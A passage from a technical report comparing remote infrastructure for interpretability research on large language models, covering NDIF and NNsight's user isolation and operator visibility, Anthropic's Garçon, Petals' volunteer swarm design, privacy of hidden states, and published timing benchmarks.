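where the colon means "every row". Applied to B's slice, it changes one row. Applied to the full batch, it would also set the three neurons in both of A's prompts, and A would get a wrong answer with no hint of the cause. With the slices in place, A's edits shouldn't reach B's answer, since attention mixes information between the tokens of one prompt and not between prompts. Small rounding differences are still possible, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different size.

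Some experiments don't fit this scheme, or fit it only with extra work:

- A change to a weight affects every row, so an experiment that edits parameters can't share a pass with one that doesn't.
- NNsight has commands to stop a run early or skip a layer. In a shared pass, A's command must not stop the model or skip the layer for B.
- The server has to pad shorter prompts to the length of the longest. If it adds the padding on the left, a long prompt from B shifts every token position in A's prompts, and A's "position 5" refers to a different token unless the server corrects for it.
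- The model pauses while a user's code runs, so one slow experiment holds up everyone in the batch.

### Has parallel sharing shipped?

NNsight already slices the batch this way for the `invoke` blocks within a single user's request. According to the NNsight guide for coding agents, a block with no prompt of its own gets every row of the batch. If a batch combined requests from several users, such a block would have to be limited to its own user's rows to avoid exposing other people's activations.

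It is less clear whether NDIF also combines requests from different users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list concurrent execution as a requirement for the framework, but when describing the implementation they leave it to future versions. *The Fabric* describes many users "sharing preloaded models simultaneously", which could mean that their requests run in parallel or that they take turns too quickly to notice. According to the NNsight guide, a request waits "in model's queue" before NDIF forwards it to the model, which also fits either reading.

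It is safer to assume that NDIF's users share a loaded model but not a forward pass, because none of this confirms that parallel sharing between users has been released.

### What one experiment could leave behind

When users take turns, it is easy to keep one user's changes to activations from affecting the next user's run. The model recomputes its activations on every run, so an overwritten hidden state doesn't carry over, and after the run NDIF detaches the operations that overwrote it.

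The model's parameters stay in memory from one run to the next. If one user set a weight to zero in the shared model, another user's results would change without an error. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore don't let experiments access the parameters directly, and users work on a copy instead.

They don't specify how much NDIF copies. One of the large matrices in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 × 53,248 numbers and takes 1.7 GB, so copying it is manageable, but a copy of the whole model would take another 810 GB. NDIF presumably copies only the parameters that a researcher requests, in which case the researcher can inspect or alter a few matrices but not retrain the model.

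NNsight lets a researcher edit a local model in place, and the edit applies to every later run until the researcher clears it. If the model were shared, the server would have to limit such an edit to that researcher's own runs.

### Garçon, a service for colleagues

These protections work only if a submitted experiment can do only what the service is designed to allow. NDIF's builders cited this requirement as part of their criticism of Garçon, an older system that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built at Anthropic for the AI company's own interpretability research.

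Garçon addressed the same problem at Anthropic, whose largest models no longer fit on one machine. A researcher launched a server by giving it a name and the location of a model, and Garçon calculated how many GPUs to use. The researcher could then attach a Python function, called a probe, to named points inside the model. When the model reached one of these points, the server ran the probe, which could save the activation or return a replacement.

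Garçon's internal arrangement resembles NDIF's. It ran one process per GPU and kept the processes synchronized. The first process received each request, broadcast it to the others and collected their results. Elhage and colleagues needed only about 1,000 lines of code for this, though they built on a lot of existing Anthropic software.

Because a probe could be any Python function, it could do more than edit a tensor. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the text that most strongly activates each neuron. The probe keeps a running list of the ten highest activations per neuron while millions of examples pass through the model, and the researcher downloads only the lists. They estimate that returning every activation would have been orders of magnitude slower.

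Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that letting users run arbitrary code makes co-tenancy unsafe, and they write that Garçon therefore required each user to allocate a separate copy of the model. The second claim is too strong. Garçon's users typically launched a new server, but Elhage and colleagues state that "multiple users may share a server", and Garçon kept each connection's saved data separate to allow this. They also kept servers running for popular models so that researchers could skip the loading time.

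The description of Garçon mentions nothing that would stop one person's probe from damaging another person's run. Anthropic could accept this because the users were colleagues who could sort out problems by talking to each other. But NDIF's users come from many institutions and mostly don't know who else is using the model.

### Isolation now that NNsight sends code

In NDIF's published design, users sent the server an intervention graph instead of arbitrary code, so that the server could check each operation against the ones it permits. An operation such as "select row 1" can't open a file or contact another computer, but a hostile or careless user could still exhaust the GPU's memory by requesting an enormous tensor.

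NNsight now sends Python code instead, using cloudpickle, the same tool that Garçon used. Version 0.5.16, the subject of Fiotto-Kaufman's January 2026 revision, sends functions as source text. Earlier versions sent bytecode, a compiled form that depends on the version of Python. With source text, a laptop running Python 3.10 can use a server running Python 3.11. Researchers can now also send their own modules with an experiment, so it doesn't fail because the server lacks them.

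These changes are convenient, but they weaken the argument that NDIF's builders made against Garçon, because the same argument now applies to NDIF. Without further protection, a submitted program could:

- read or change the real parameters instead of a copy
- search the server's memory for another user's data
- open network connections
- run forever

An experiment can be dangerous before it runs, because Python's pickle format, which cloudpickle builds on, lets data run code while a program is loading it.

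Accidents are probably more common than attacks. PyTorch has settings that apply to a whole process, such as the default number format or whether to track gradients. If A's code changes one of them and nothing resets it, B's experiment may behave differently, and B would have no reason to suspect another user.

*National Deep Inference Fabric*, the README for NDIF's open-source server code, mentions no restriction on users' code that would replace the restricted graph, and neither does the chapter on remote execution in NNsight's guide. The README explains how to build and run the server's parts in Docker containers. A container separates the software inside it from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't separate two users whose code runs on the same loaded model within it. The automated reviewer of version 0.5.16 reported no security problems, but it reviewed the library on the researcher's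 side, not the server.

NDIF's published safety argument is still based on a design that NDIF has since replaced, though it may well have protections that these documents leave out. The usual remedy for untrusted code is to run each job in a fresh process, but that is awkward here because the process would need access to 810 GB of loaded weights. An operator could instead run the user's code in a separate, restricted process and pass only the requested activations back and forth. This would add a copy at every intervention, which means little overhead for a ten-token prompt but a lot for the 3.4 GB tensor in the earlier example.

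The researcher also has to trust NDIF. When the server sends part of an experiment back to the laptop, the laptop runs the code it receives. That code should be the researcher's own, but the researcher relies on NDIF to ensure that it is.

### What the operator can see

The computation runs on NDIF's machines, so NDIF's operators can in principle see all of it. The API key links each request to an account. The request contains the prompts and the experiment, and the server holds the saved values until the laptop downloads them. Any text the code prints also passes through the server. Since version 0.5.16, NNsight attaches the source code of each intervention, so the operators receive the method in readable form. A graph would also have revealed the operations, but without the researcher's variable names and comments.

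In its README, NDIF doesn't specify which details of a request the production server logs or how long it keeps results. It tells developers to read the log of the front end's container to check that the server has started, but it manages the production server's settings separately. NNsight has an option to turn off remote logging, but this appears to control the status messages on the researcher's own screen, not the server's records. A researcher with unpublished ideas or confidential prompts would have to ask NDIF directly.

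Bau treats this visibility as a reason to have a neutral operator. Application developers are reluctant to share their fine-tuning data with the companies that build large models, because those companies may compete with them. A host that neither builds models nor sells applications has less reason to exploit what it sees. Developers still have to trust the host, because it receives their data.

An operator can also monitor how much data leaves the service. This matters for closed models, whose owners would worry that a user might copy the weights through the interface. Bau proposed limiting outgoing bandwidth so tightly, relative to the model's size, that copying the weights would take months or years even with all users' allowances combined, and an attentive operator would notice long before the copying finished.

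A limit of this kind would be strict. For a closed model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stretching the copying over a year means

810 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 26 KB per second

for all users together. A single hidden state in a model that wide takes 33 KB. The Louvre listing, which saves about three million scores, would produce roughly 6 MB and use up the whole service's allowance for four minutes. Bau's answer is that researchers can do their legitimate work inside the service and download very little. That holds for an experiment that ends in one number, such as the difference between two words' scores. It would be a serious constraint for anyone who needs to collect activations in bulk and analyse them at home.

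## Petals: how volunteers' machines run a model together

Petals is open-source software that relies on volunteers' idle GPUs, whereas NDIF depends on an institution that can keep sixteen data-centre GPUs running. According to Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), engineers and researchers built the software within BigScience, the collaboration that also released the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM.

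The team's first main paper, *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), introduced the system. The second, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), gave its algorithms and more benchmarks. Both use BLOOM as their main test case. BLOOM has 70 layers, hidden states of 14,336 numbers each, and 352 GB of weights at 16-bit precision.

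### Servers, clients and a shared directory

A server in Petals is a machine with a GPU that holds several consecutive layers of the model. A client is the machine a researcher works on, and one computer can be both a server and a client.

Clients find servers through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines store together, so no central computer has to maintain it. Each server regularly publishes an entry listing the layers it holds and how many tokens per second it can process.

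The client keeps the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start and hidden states into scores at the end. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,880 tokens, each with a vector of 14,336 numbers, so the table has 250,880 × 14,336 ≈ 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the model. A client needs 12 GB of ordinary memory to hold it, but no GPU for simple text generation. In *Petals*, Willison reports that he tried the public swarm from Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, and that it worked as advertised, though he had to download 8 GB of the model.

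A server needs a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory, which many gaming PCs have. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM would fill the memory of 44 GPUs of that size.

### One token through the chain

Suppose seven servers hold ten layers each, and a researcher asks BLOOM to continue "The Colosseum is in the city of":

1. The client looks up the servers in the directory and picks a chain that covers all 70 layers.
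2. It converts the prompt's tokens into vectors and sends them to the server with the first ten layers.
3. That server runs its layers and passes on the resulting hidden states. It also stores each token's attention keys and values, the intermediate results that later tokens will need.
4. The other six servers do the same with their own layers.
5. The client receives the final hidden states, computes the scores and chooses the next token, say "Rome".
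6. To continue, the client sends only the vector for "Rome" down the chain, because the servers still have the keys and values of the earlier tokens.

Accounts differ on how hidden states get from one server to the next. In the basic version, each server returns its output to the client, which forwards it to the next server. Borzunov and colleagues (2023) write that sending the output to the client and the next server at the same time is faster in practice. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Petals as always forwarding through the client. With seven servers, forwarding through the client takes fourteen network trips per token, and sending directly takes eight.

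### Moving hidden states instead of weights

One hidden state of BLOOM at 16 bits takes

14,336 × 2 bytes = 28,672 bytes ≈ 29 KB.

A 100 Mbit/s connection transmits one token's activations in 2.3 milliseconds, but a message from Europe to North America can easily take 50 milliseconds to arrive, however small it is. Each token has to pass through the whole chain of machines before the next one can start, so delay between machines affects generation speed much more than bandwidth does.

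Bandwidth becomes important when a researcher processes many texts at once. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, each hop carries

32 × 512 × 28,672 bytes ≈ 470 MB,

which takes 38 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Petals splits such a batch into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so one server can work on a piece while the next piece is still on its way. This hides some of the transfer time, but the connection still has to carry all the data.

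The main alternative for someone with a single small GPU is offloading. The weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, and the software copies each layer to the GPU just before running it. To generate one token, it has to copy the entire model. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes 176 GB, and the fastest connection that Borzunov and colleagues consider carries 256 Gbit/s, or 32 GB/s:

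176 GB ÷ 32 GB/s = 5.5 seconds per token.

Offloading copies a model's layers to the GPU as they are needed, which takes about 22 seconds from a solid-state disk. Petals avoids this copying because every layer stays on its GPU, and only kilobytes travel between machines. Offloading compares better with large batches, because it copies each layer once for thousands of tokens, while the traffic in Petals grows with every token.

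### How a client chooses servers

Several servers usually hold the same layer, so the client has a choice of chains. Sun and colleagues model the time per token as a sum over the servers j in the chain:

T = Σⱼ (rⱼ + kⱼ · cⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the round-trip delay between the client and the server, kⱼ is the number of layers the server runs, and cⱼ is its computing time per layer. Petals estimates the same quantities. The client pings servers to measure the delays, and each server measures its own speed.

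Suppose the client still needs a route through 14 layers. A fast server on another continent holds all of them. Its round trip takes 100 ms and it runs each layer in 5 ms, for a total of 100 + 14 × 5 = 170 ms. Two slower servers nearby hold seven layers each. Each has a round trip of 10 ms and runs each layer in 10 ms, so the route through both takes 2 × (10 + 7 × 10) = 160 ms, and the client picks it.

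Finding the best complete chain of servers is a shortest-path problem, like finding a route on a road map. Petals uses D* Lite, an algorithm that can repair an existing route after a change, so the client doesn't have to restart the search when a server leaves.

### How a server chooses layers

A swarm can process text only as fast as its weakest layer allows, and if no server holds some layer, it can't process anything. A joining server therefore goes where capacity is lowest. Let tᵢ be the combined throughput of all servers that hold layer i, and let K be the number of layers the newcomer can fit. It starts at

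start = argminᵢ sorted([tᵢ, tᵢ₊₁, …, tᵢ₊ₖ₋₁]), where the last index is i + K − 1.

The server takes every run of K consecutive layers, sorts the throughputs within each run from lowest to highest, and compares the sorted lists number by number. It chooses the run with the lowest list.

Suppose a model has six layers with throughputs of 30, 10, 20, 10, 10 and 40 tokens per second, and a new server has room for two. The sorted lists for the five possible pairs of adjacent layers are (10, 30), (10, 20), (10, 20), (10, 10) and (10, 40). The server loads the fourth and fifth layers because that pair relieves two bottlenecks. The second layer still limits the swarm to 10 tokens per second, so the next new server will load it.

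Servers also repeat this calculation while running, and switch layers if the move would eventually raise the swarm's throughput by at least 20%. A lower threshold makes servers switch too often, and every switch destroys the keys and values of the sessions using those layers.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the rule with 206 simulated participants, of whom 100 to 110 were online at peak times and 15 to 25 at the quietest times. With the rule, the swarm mostly stayed within 10–15% of the best possible throughput. When servers picked layers at random, throughput was zero most of the time because some part of the model was missing.

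Sun and colleagues show that placing layers and routing requests optimally is an NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Their approximate method cut inference times by 60–80% compared with Petals' rules, in experiments and simulations with short prompts and long answers. One difficulty they identify is that a GPU's memory must hold both layers and the keys and values of running sessions. The keys and values for one 2,048-token session in BLOOM take about 117 MB per layer. Three layers at 8 bits take 7.4 GB, so a GPU with 8 GB that holds them has room for one such session at most.

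### When a server disappears

Volunteers switch off their computers without warning, and a server that leaves takes its stored keys and values with it. Petals keeps a second record to deal with this. The client saves everything it has sent to each part of the chain, and if a server fails:

1. The client removes that server from its list and finds one or more replacements for the missing layers.
2. It sends them all the saved inputs for those layers.
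3. The replacements recompute the keys and values, and generation continues from the same token.

For a 1,000-token session, the client resends about 29 MB, which takes 2.3 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. The other machines in the chain don't need to recompute anything.

To test this, the team ran a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one machine and made transfers fail at random. They compared it with starting the text again after each failure, and with storing no keys and values at all, so that every step recomputes all earlier tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the speeds in steps per second were:

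| Method | No failures | 0.1% of transfers fail | 1% of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 15.5 | 0.48 | did not finish in an hour |
| Recompute everything at each step | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Starting again after a failure does so badly because long texts need thousands of transfers. If each token takes four transfers and each transfer has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of completing 1,024 tokens without a failure is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1.7%. When nothing failed, Petals was slower than the restarting method, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to Petals' less mature code.

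### Compression

Petals compresses the weights so that each server can hold more layers. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM needs 22 small GPUs instead of 44, so data makes fewer hops between machines and fewer machines can fail. The 8-bit method keeps 16 bits for the roughly 0.1% of values that are unusually large, because rounding those causes the largest errors. For Llama 2 70B, the Petals team used a 4-bit format.

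Petals also compresses hidden states before sending them. It scales the numbers in small groups and rounds them to 8 bits, which halves the traffic, from 29 KB to about 14 KB for BLOOM.

Compressing the weights from 16 to 8 bits hardly affected accuracy. Averaged over three language benchmarks, BLOOM's score went from 70.1 to 70.3, and that of OPT-175B, a similar model from Meta, went from 75.3 to 74.9. But these benchmarks don't measure how much the activations changed. Petals also rounds hidden states when one server sends them to the next, so the rounding probably depends on which chain of servers is used. Two runs of the same prompt on different chains could therefore give slightly different activations.

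### Training with frozen servers

Training all of BLOOM's parameters with Adam, a common optimizer, would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. Petals instead supports methods that leave the model unchanged and train a small number of extra parameters, such as the LoRA adapters described earlier or soft prompts, which are trainable vectors that the client puts in front of the text.

For a text classifier with a soft prompt, one training step goes as follows:

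1. The client adds its trainable vectors to a batch of texts and sends the batch through the chain.
2. It applies a small classifier of its own to the final hidden states and computes the error.
3. It sends the gradient of that error back through the chain in reverse order. Each server returns the gradient with respect to the hidden states it received.
4. The client updates its vectors and its classifier.

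The servers calculate gradients but never change their weights. Many clients can therefore train on the same servers without affecting one another, and a client that loses a server during a step can repeat the failed pass.

The team measured training speed on three servers, each with one A100 (a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory). For 32 texts of 128 tokens with 16 trainable vectors, the forward pass processed 272.6 tokens per second and the backward pass 82.8, so one training step takes a little over a minute. Training the model to predict text is 5 to 10 times slower if the client has no GPU, because the client itself has to compute 250,880 scores for every token.

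### Speed in the published tests

The papers report how fast BLOOM generates a single text, one token per step, and how fast it processes 64 texts of 128 tokens each in one pass.

| Set-up | Connection | One text (tokens/s) | 64 texts (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 servers, one A100 each | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.66 | 182.0 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 | 112.2 |
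| 12 smaller virtual servers | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 | 180.0 |
| Same | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 | 44.3 |
| 14 real servers on two continents | 100–1,000 Mbit/s internet | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading, measured on one A100 | none | 0.05 | 152.4 |
| Offloading, theoretical best on one GPU | none | 0.18 | 170.3 |

The results fit the calculated transfer times. On three servers, cutting the bandwidth to a tenth added less than 0.02 seconds per token, and raising the round-trip delay to 100 ms added 0.21 seconds. On twelve servers, the slower connection added 0.95 seconds, nearly all of it from delay. For the batch of 64 texts, both bandwidth and delay affected speed.

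The fourteen real servers belonged to individuals and university laboratories in Europe and North America. They had a mix of gaming and workstation GPUs, and four were behind firewalls. This swarm generated 0.83 tokens per second, 4.6 times as fast as perfect offloading and about 17 times as fast as the offloading the team measured. The project's claim of "up to 10x faster than offloading" is a fair round figure for generating one text at a time.

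The claim doesn't hold for large batches, where the real swarm, at 179.4 tokens per second, was only slightly faster than perfect offloading, at 170.3. Borzunov and colleagues calculated in 2022 that offloading on three A100s could reach 325.1 tokens per second, more than Petals reached on three A100s in any of these tests. A researcher collecting activations from thousands of texts may therefore do just as well with offloading, if they have enough ordinary memory for the weights.

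Sharing slowed each user only moderately. When eight clients shared the twelve virtual servers over the slow connection, each ran about 20% slower than it would have alone. In another setup, ten clients used the same slow connection to share ten servers, each with an RTX 3090 (a high-end gaming GPU). Every client got 0.34 tokens per second, compared with 0.04 from offloading on one of those GPUs.

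The team also ran Llama 2 70B on three T4s, older GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, and got 2.29 tokens per second, compared with 0.14 using offloading. The project's README, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists up to 6 tokens per second for the same model but doesn't specify the hardware.

### Which internals a client can reach

Petals gives a client the hidden states between layers. A client can ask a server to run only some of its layers, so a researcher can stop after any layer, even in the middle of a server's range. This is enough for several of the methods from earlier sections:

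- **The logit lens** runs entirely on the client once it has the hidden state, because the client already holds the output matrix.
- **Activation patching** works at any layer boundary, with the client making the edit.
- **Attribution patching** works at the same places, because servers return gradients with respect to hidden states.

A Petals client can't read or change the values a server computes inside a layer. These include the outputs of single neurons and attention heads, and the attention pattern, which is how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. The client therefore can't run the NNsight experiment that turns "truth" into "lie", which sets three neurons inside layer 16. It also can't change the model weights on somebody else's server.

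A researcher can get around this by running the relevant layer on their own machine. The weights are public, and one layer of BLOOM takes about 4.9 GB at 16 bits. The client would fetch the hidden states that enter the layer, compute the layer locally with any changes, and send the output back to the swarm. That is practical for one or two layers, but an experiment that compares neurons throughout the model would need all 70.

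This restriction also protects the volunteers. According to the README, hosting a server doesn't let other people run custom code on their computers. NDIF now accepts Python code, which gives researchers much more access but creates the harder problem of isolating users.

### Servers that return wrong results

Anyone can join a public swarm, so a client may get wrong hidden states from a broken or malicious server. These errors might give a chatbot user an odd answer, but a researcher running an interpretability experiment could mistake their effects for a discovery about the model.

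Borzunov and colleagues propose three defences:

- **Spot checks.** Special validator machines send test requests that look like ordinary ones and ban servers that answer incorrectly. This takes some of the swarm's capacity, and a bad server can do damage until a validator catches it.
- **Duplicate runs.** The client sends its data through two or more chains with no servers in common and compares the results. Two chains double the computing cost, and the swarm needs at least two full copies of the model. The check fails if the same attacker controls servers in both.
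- **Deposits.** A server's owner stakes points and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every input and output. Anyone who proves an output wrong can claim the stake. This requires a points system and a trusted third party to settle disputes.

They present these as ideas for future work and don't measure how much overhead any of them would add. Comparing results is also difficult in practice because different GPUs can round the same calculation differently. A check would have to allow small differences, and a careful attacker could hide small changes within that margin. Petals' checksums for direct sending don't help, since they only confirm that the client and the next server received the same data.

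### What servers can learn about a prompt

The server with the first layers can easily read the prompt. It receives each token as a vector taken from the public embedding table, so it can look up the matching token. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged this from the start and advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust.

Later layers mix information from many tokens, but several papers from 2025 found that this doesn't hide the text well. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) covers six models and includes an attack that trains a second model to translate hidden states back into text, as if they were a foreign language. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the attack reached an F1 score of 81.6 out of 100, a measure that combines how much of the prompt it recovered with how much of the recovered text was correct. The attack was not tested on a Petals swarm, but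 a Petals server receives the same kind of data.

Two other papers use Petals as an example. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructs prompts from the outputs that pass between participants. It describes a Petals client that keeps a few of the model's layers as well as the embeddings, which doesn't match Petals' own papers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) also considers an attacker who is last in a chain of five participants and has to work back through 80% of the model's layers. The researchers informed Petals' developers 60 days before publication and conclude that the common defences don't simply fix the problem.

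The surest protection is a private swarm, which Petals supports. A few laboratories that trust one another can connect their own machines, but they lose the volunteers' hardware and need enough GPUs for a full copy of the model. Borzunov and colleagues also mention secure multi-party computation, which lets machines calculate on data that none of them can read but is usually far slower than ordinary computation. Another option they mention is GPUs that keep data hidden from their owners, but requiring these would exclude most of the gaming GPUs that Petals was designed to use. Such protection matters for medical records or an unpublished set of test questions, but not much for prompts about the Colosseum.

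### The code and the public swarm in 2026

Public development of Petals has stopped. According to ecosyste.ms data from May 2026, the code last changed on 7 September 2024 and the last tagged release was in September 2023. The developers haven't archived the repository, but ecosyste.ms lists no active maintainers. In the year to October 2025, users proposed five changes to the code and nobody merged any. The newest version on the Petals package page is still 2.2.0.post1.

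The last updates added Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B to the README's list of models. Newer models with a different internal structure would probably need new code, which somebody outside the project would have to write. Sun and colleagues' improved placement method came more than a year after the last change, so the official version can't include it.

The public swarm's current state is less clear. It can run without active developers as long as volunteers keep every layer of some model online, but there is no good evidence that it was still serving a complete large model in 2026. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, an undated guide, explains how to connect machines to the swarm and how to see which models are complete on the project's status page. Researchers should check that page before planning a project around the swarm. They can still set up a private swarm with the existing code, though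 the installation instructions specify an old version of Nvidia's software, which may not work smoothly with new GPUs.

Other projects have continued the idea of pooling scattered hardware. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the computing clusters of research institutions, rather than volunteers' PCs, and gives users access to all of them through one API. It reports that the system had run for more than 22 months and served over 13 million requests from more than 1,000 researchers, across 142 models. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decentralised network that also tries to protect users' privacy. SwarmLLM, an early-stage project, is closest to Petals in spirit. New machines join its public swarm automatically, and the software can split a model between machines.

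All three are mainly for generating text. They may replace Petals for people who want to chat with a large model, but an interpretability researcher would first need to check whether they give access to hidden states.

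## What remote experiments cost in time and data transfer

Running an experiment remotely avoids the wait for a model to load, but adds time to send the request and fetch the result. Whether this saves time overall depends on the size of the model, the number of runs and, above all, how much data comes back.

Most of the published timings come from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF. Their standard task is activation patching on one batch of 32 prompts. The prompts test whether a model can identify who receives something. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

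### NNsight compared with other local libraries

TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit are libraries for reading and changing a model's activations on the researcher's own hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran these three libraries and NNsight on a machine with four H100s, without NDIF. They tested each library on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma-7B (8.5 billion, despite its name) and Llama 3.1 8B.

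| Library | Loading, in seconds (GPT2-XL / Gemma / Llama) | Patching, in milliseconds (GPT2-XL / Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 / 6.1 / 4.5 | 73 / 220 / 352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 / 6.3 / 5.7 | 74 / 222 / 348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 / 21.6 / 20.6 | 205 / 208 / 332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 / 6.4 / 6.0 | 73 / 227 / 335 |

On Gemma and Llama, the patching times differed by less than 10%. TransformerLens took around three times as long to load a model, probably because it first converts the weights to a standard format. It also took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the loading time the only exception to otherwise similar times.

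NNsight's way of attaching an experiment to a model therefore adds almost no time, and the delays in the remote tests come from the service and the network. Speed is no reason for someone with their own GPUs to choose or avoid NNsight.

### Exclusive allocation compared with NDIF

For the remote test, the team used OPT, a family of Meta models of many sizes. Under exclusive allocation, the researcher loads the weights and then patches. With NDIF, the weights are already in memory, so for setup the researcher only has to prepare a local copy of the model without weights. Times are in seconds. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the number of runs at which exclusive allocation becomes faster overall if the researcher loads the model only once.

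| Parameters | Loading, own allocation | Patching, own allocation | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF | Runs until own allocation is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
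| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 17 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 28 |

Patching alone is slower on NDIF at every model size. The extra time is between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds up to 30 billion parameters, which fits the description "roughly constant", but it rises to 0.85 seconds at 66 billion. NDIF saves time only because users don't have to load the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say remote execution starts to save time at 3 billion parameters. For a single run, the threshold in the table is lower, at 1.3 billion, although NDIF's setup time for that model varied a lot.

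The team also timed two Llama 3.1 models. Loading the 70B model took 43.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds of setup on NDIF, and patching took 1.99 seconds locally and 2.37 remotely. At these speeds, exclusive allocation takes 114 runs to make up for the slower loading, four times as many as for OPT-66B, a model of nearly the same size. The break-even point depends on the model and the disk it loads from, so 28 and 114 runs are only rough guides.

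The measured overhead of remote execution was 19% for Llama 3.1 70B and 45% for OPT-66B. This is modest, but more than the "minimal overhead compared to local execution" that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim for large models on the project's web page. For Llama 3.1 8B, patching took three times as long remotely as locally.

The overhead adds up in a large sweep. At the OPT-66B speeds, 1,260 separate patches would take about 40 minutes on an exclusive allocation, including loading the model, and 58 minutes on NDIF. Bundling the patches in a session should remove much of the difference, because the laptop then contacts the server once instead of 1,260 times.

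The comparison also leaves out factors that would favour NDIF. It counts time only from when the GPUs are available, but a researcher may wait hours for them on a busy cluster. It assumes that the researcher keeps the model loaded between runs, even while the GPUs sit idle.

Two gaps make the results harder to apply today. None of the timed models has more than about 70 billion parameters, so we have no measurement for Llama 3.1 405B, the kind of model that most needs a shared service. If loading time grew in proportion to size, the 405B model would take about four minutes to load, but splitting it over two machines could change both that figure and the patching time. The tests also used NNsight's older graph design, and nobody seems to have published timings for the version that sends Python code.

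### Waiting behind other users

These timings are for a service with no other users in the queue. In a separate test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 users sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the same time. Each request had a prompt of up to 24 tokens and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and individual times became more variable.

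One would expect this straight line when the server runs requests one after another. It also gives a way to estimate when a queue cancels out NDIF's advantage. For one patch on Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves about 42.5 seconds in total. If every request ahead in the queue is a similar patch that occupies the model for 2 seconds, about 21 of them would cancel out the saving.

Real queues are less regular than the simulated one. The simulated requests were about as small as a request can be, and a single long training session could take longer than 21 patches. On a busy service, waiting times will probably depend more on the mix of jobs than on the number of users.

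There is little evidence on how much time this saves over a whole project. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of NDIF's software in Germany. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that they had saved 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. These were guesses rather than measurements, and the fractions suggest that only six people answered.

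### Petals compared with NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals and NDIF on two tasks. They installed private copies of both systems on a server with one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The client connected to the server over a network that carried about 60 MB per second.

NDIF and Petals were about equally fast in plain inference. The Petals client sends token vectors and receives the final hidden states. NDIF could have returned just the next token, but the team had it return the final hidden states too, so that both systems sent back the same data.

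NDIF was clearly faster than Petals at activation patching, though the team shows the results only in a chart, without exact times. The Petals client had to fetch the hidden states, edit them, send them back, and then receive the final hidden states to calculate the effect of the patch. NDIF edited the hidden states and calculated the effect on the server, and returned only the effect.

NDIF's builders designed this test, and they chose a task that Petals was not made for. But the result follows from how the two systems work, so it would be surprising if somebody else found the opposite. The size of the gap is another matter, since it depends on the model and the connection. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens and a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's hidden states take

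32 × 15 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.9 MB,

which is 0.07 seconds each way at 60 MB per second. For a model as wide as the 405B one, on a 100 Mbit/s connection, it would be 1.3 seconds each way. Petals can halve these times by rounding hidden states to 8 bits.

The set-up was also unusually favorable to both systems. With a single server, Petals had no hops between volunteers' machines and no servers dropping out, and NDIF had no queue and no model split over several GPUs. A fairer test would compare a real swarm, like the fourteen-server one in Petals' own benchmarks, with the public NDIF service at a busy hour, but no such comparison exists.

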